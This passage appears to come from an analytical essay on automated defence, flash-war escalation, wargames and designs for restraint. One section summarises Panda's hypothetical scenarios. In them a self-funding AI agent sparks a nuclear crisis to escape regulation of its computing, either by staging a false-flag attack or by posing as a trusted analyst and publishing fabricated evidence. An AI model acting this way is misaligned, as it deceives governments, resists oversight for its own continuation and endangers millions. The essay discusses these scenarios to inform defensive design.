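Competition may still persuade governments to automate more than they want to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) reports that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for people a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". Handing control to machines might seem necessary at that point, but people could lose the ability to manage escalation or end the war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a widespread worry about "flash wars".

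That phrase comes from the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. An investment fund's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in a market that was already falling. The program set its selling speed by the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss that afternoon.

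Each program followed a rule that would have worked on an ordinary day, but the rules interacted badly. Two automated defenders could get into a similar cycle if, for example, one scanned the other's network to trace an intrusion and the other treated the scan as an attack.

The comparison between the 2010 trading programs and AI-assisted defenders fails in several respects. Exchanges could stop the programs from trading, and prices began to recover after one exchange's software automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Rival states have no authority with that power over them, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Many traders also left the market, which a country under attack cannot do.

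In another respect, the crash makes automated defence look more dangerous than it is. Trading programs constantly react to one another, but two defenders that only block attacks on their own territory have nothing to react to unless one side attacks. A chain of responses can form only if at least one response crosses the border.

Errors can also spread quickly within one side's defences. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but airlines still cancelled thousands of flights. No attacker was involved, and the damage fell on the people the software was supposed to protect, so it gave nobody a reason to strike first. A faulty update to software that could retaliate would have been much more dangerous.

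Rivals usually cannot see how each other's defences are set, as Schelling found with warning thresholds. Software makes the problem worse. An operator can switch a system from requiring confirmation to firing automatically with one command, so an inspection in the morning would reveal little about the setting that afternoon.

### RAND's wargame with automated forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had many automated weapons. The game led to inadvertent escalation, which RAND attributes partly to the speed of the automated systems. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had.

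According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. Japan and the United States then held a naval exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

The trouble began when China, on its AI's advice, sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to stop Japanese civilian ships from leaving port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the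 Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with some damage and casualties. If the game had continued, the United States would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

Automatic missile defence does not seem to have provoked anyone in this game. The escalation came from a move the other side did not understand, and from players who thought destroying an uncrewed vehicle carried little risk. Nobody in this account strikes because they expect to be struck within minutes, so the game is better evidence of misunderstanding than of preemption. It was also a single exercise, and other players might have acted differently.

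RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The Japanese and American players in its wargame were closer to the safer arrangement, but they left the initiative to China. Governments may therefore be reluctant to keep people in charge of decisions if they expect an opponent to gain from moving faster.

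### Secret access that will not last

Attackers often break into a network long before they intend to damage it. They may rely on a software flaw unknown to the defender. Once the defender finds and patches the flaw, the attacker may lose access, so the attacker has a window of opportunity somewhat like that of a declining state.

Suppose a state has secret access to a rival's air defence network, and the rival has a 2% chance of finding it on any given day. The access has an 82% chance of surviving a ten-day crisis. If AI raises the daily chance of discovery to 20%, the chance of survival falls to 11%. A state that expects war by the end of the crisis therefore has a strong reason to use the access now. It may also notice the rival searching harder than usual and take this as a sign that the rival is preparing for war.

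Better defence has the opposite effect over longer periods, because it leaves intruders with fewer secret footholds. If a state gains one new foothold a month and each lasts ten months on average, it will usually have about ten. If each lasts one month, it will have about one. AI that finds flaws quickly therefore increases the pressure to use each foothold but reduces their number. The most dangerous time may be the changeover, when a state still has many old footholds and learns that its rival is about to install much better software.

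The holder also has reasons to wait, because using a foothold to cause damage usually reveals it, and many footholds are more valuable for spying. If the holder expects peace to last, losing one is no reason to start a war. The pressure to act early becomes serious mainly when the holder already thinks a conflict is likely and the access would decide something important at the start of it. Defenders can reduce the pressure by making sure that no single network is that important.

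### Two watchmen and a troublemaker

Schelling ended his 1958 analysis with two armed watchmen who patrol the same dark building. Each may meet either the other watchman or a burglar, and is tempted to shoot on sight. They have no quarrel with each other, and both would be safer if they could agree to be a little slower to shoot. The Patriot battery and the fighter that bombed it were in a similar position.

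A real burglar makes such an agreement harder. Schelling noted that a threat from outside gives each watchman more reason to stay alert, although any two can still gain by becoming somewhat less likely to shoot each other. Allies can also use passwords, which Patriot's electronic identification system was supposed to provide. Rivals are unlikely to share a code because an attacker could use it to pass as a friend.

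The number of possible mistakes grows quickly with the number of defenders. Two automated defenders form one pair, while ten form 45. If each pair has a 1% chance of a mistaken clash in a year, and the chances are independent, ten defenders have about a 36% chance of at least one clash that year. Limiting defenders to blocking would keep most mistakes from spreading to a third defender, though it would not prevent every mistake.

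A third party may also want two others to fight. Arthur Lee Burns, a political scientist at the Australian National University, analysed this danger in his 1959 paper *Rationale of Catalytic War*. The third party needs to be able to commit violence anonymously. Schelling, who cited Burns, added that the problem changes if each side can see the other's radar screen, since this would help it understand why the other is alarmed.

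In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) asks whether an AI agent that earns money and pays for its own computing could provoke a war between two nuclear-armed states. The agent would not need to want a war. If both states were about to regulate the computers it depended on, it might start a crisis between them as a distraction, for example by attacking one and leaving evidence that pointed to the other.

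In another of Panda's scenarios, an AI agent poses as an independent analyst of a country's missiles and builds a good record. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base. A rival's intelligence service believes the evidence because the source has always been right before, and raises its alert level. Even if investigators discover that an AI agent was responsible, a frightened government may suspect that its enemy controls the agent.

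Panda acknowledges that the plausibility of these scenarios is debatable. They require an agent that can support itself, escape notice and deceive intelligence services that have capable AI of their own. But human hackers and governments could use many of the same methods, so the danger does not depend on such agents.

Automatic retaliation would make it easier for the troublemaker to start a war between two cautious governments. To set off a counterstrike, the troublemaker would only have to produce signals that exceed the software's warning threshold, rather than convince ministers who can ask questions and wait for further evidence. It might also be able to practise on a copy of the software beforehand.

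Uncertainty about who is responsible for an attack also creates a dilemma. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that deterrence depends on an aggressor thinking it might be caught. If AI makes attackers harder to identify, a government may be tempted to retaliate on weaker evidence to keep its threats believable, but that would make it easier to trick. Blocking attacks more reliably avoids the dilemma, because a defender can stop a missile or an intrusion without knowing who is behind it.

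### Designing defenders that others need not fear

Defenders most need speed when blocking an attack and delay before doing anything irreversible. An AI-assisted network defender could discard a malicious message at once and isolate a suspicious computer for ten minutes, with an analyst deciding whether to extend the isolation. It would need a person's approval to act outside its own network. Because the isolation is temporary, it would end after many false alarms without anyone having to step in.

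Human confirmation works only if the person has time and can judge the evidence. Hawley writes that the US military's requirement for "positive human control" has sometimes meant little more than having someone sit at the controls. People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then making a good decision in the last minute. Requiring confirmation therefore makes more sense before a counterstrike, which can often wait for hours, than before every interception.

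Operators also have to know what their commands will do. An order to prepare a launcher should never also cause it to fire, as it did in the F-18 shootdown. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and trained them on incidents like those in Iraq. Hawley thought the training was still too short. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, which would also require new software and displays.

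Limits on retaliation can reduce the harm from a mistaken response even after a person has approved it. A government could require evidence from two independent sources and restrict the first response to the equipment that carried out the attack. It could also build in a pause like the one the exchange used to interrupt the flash crash, which worked without anyone first identifying what had gone wrong. A defender that took more than a set number of actions in a minute would stop everything except blocking and call for a person.

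These precautions reassure a rival only if it knows about them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government has a reason to keep a public promise, because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. But a later government may have different aims, and the gains from breaking the promise may outweigh the damage. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which make the threatening action very difficult or impossible.

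The equivalent for an automated defender is to build it without the ability to attack. A rival cannot easily check a software setting, but it can observe that an interceptor is too short-ranged to reach its territory. The absence of an ability to attack is harder to show in computer networks, because a state can keep attack software on machines outsiders have never seen. Separating the defensive system from those machines would still prevent a false alarm in one from setting off the other, and inspectors might find that separation easier to verify than a promise to wait. Patell and Guest argue that restraint does not have to be perfectly convincing. A rival that is unsure whether it is in danger may need only modestly more reassurance to decide against attacking.

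Governments can also prepare for the moments after an accident. Schelling recommended quickly telling the other side that an accident had happened and asking it to wait until the situation was clearer. The other side would find this easier to believe with proof, which the models in Payne's games lacked. States could arrange such proof beforehand, for example by agreeing to share records of what an automated defender detected and did.

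Automated forces would also need a plan for standing down together, like the one Schelling recommended for nuclear bombers. Once both sides have set their defences to fire without confirmation, neither will want to be the first to require it again. Schelling suggested that each side temporarily accept more observation than usual. An operator can change a setting in a second, but in a crisis a government might need hours or days to persuade its rival that the change is real.
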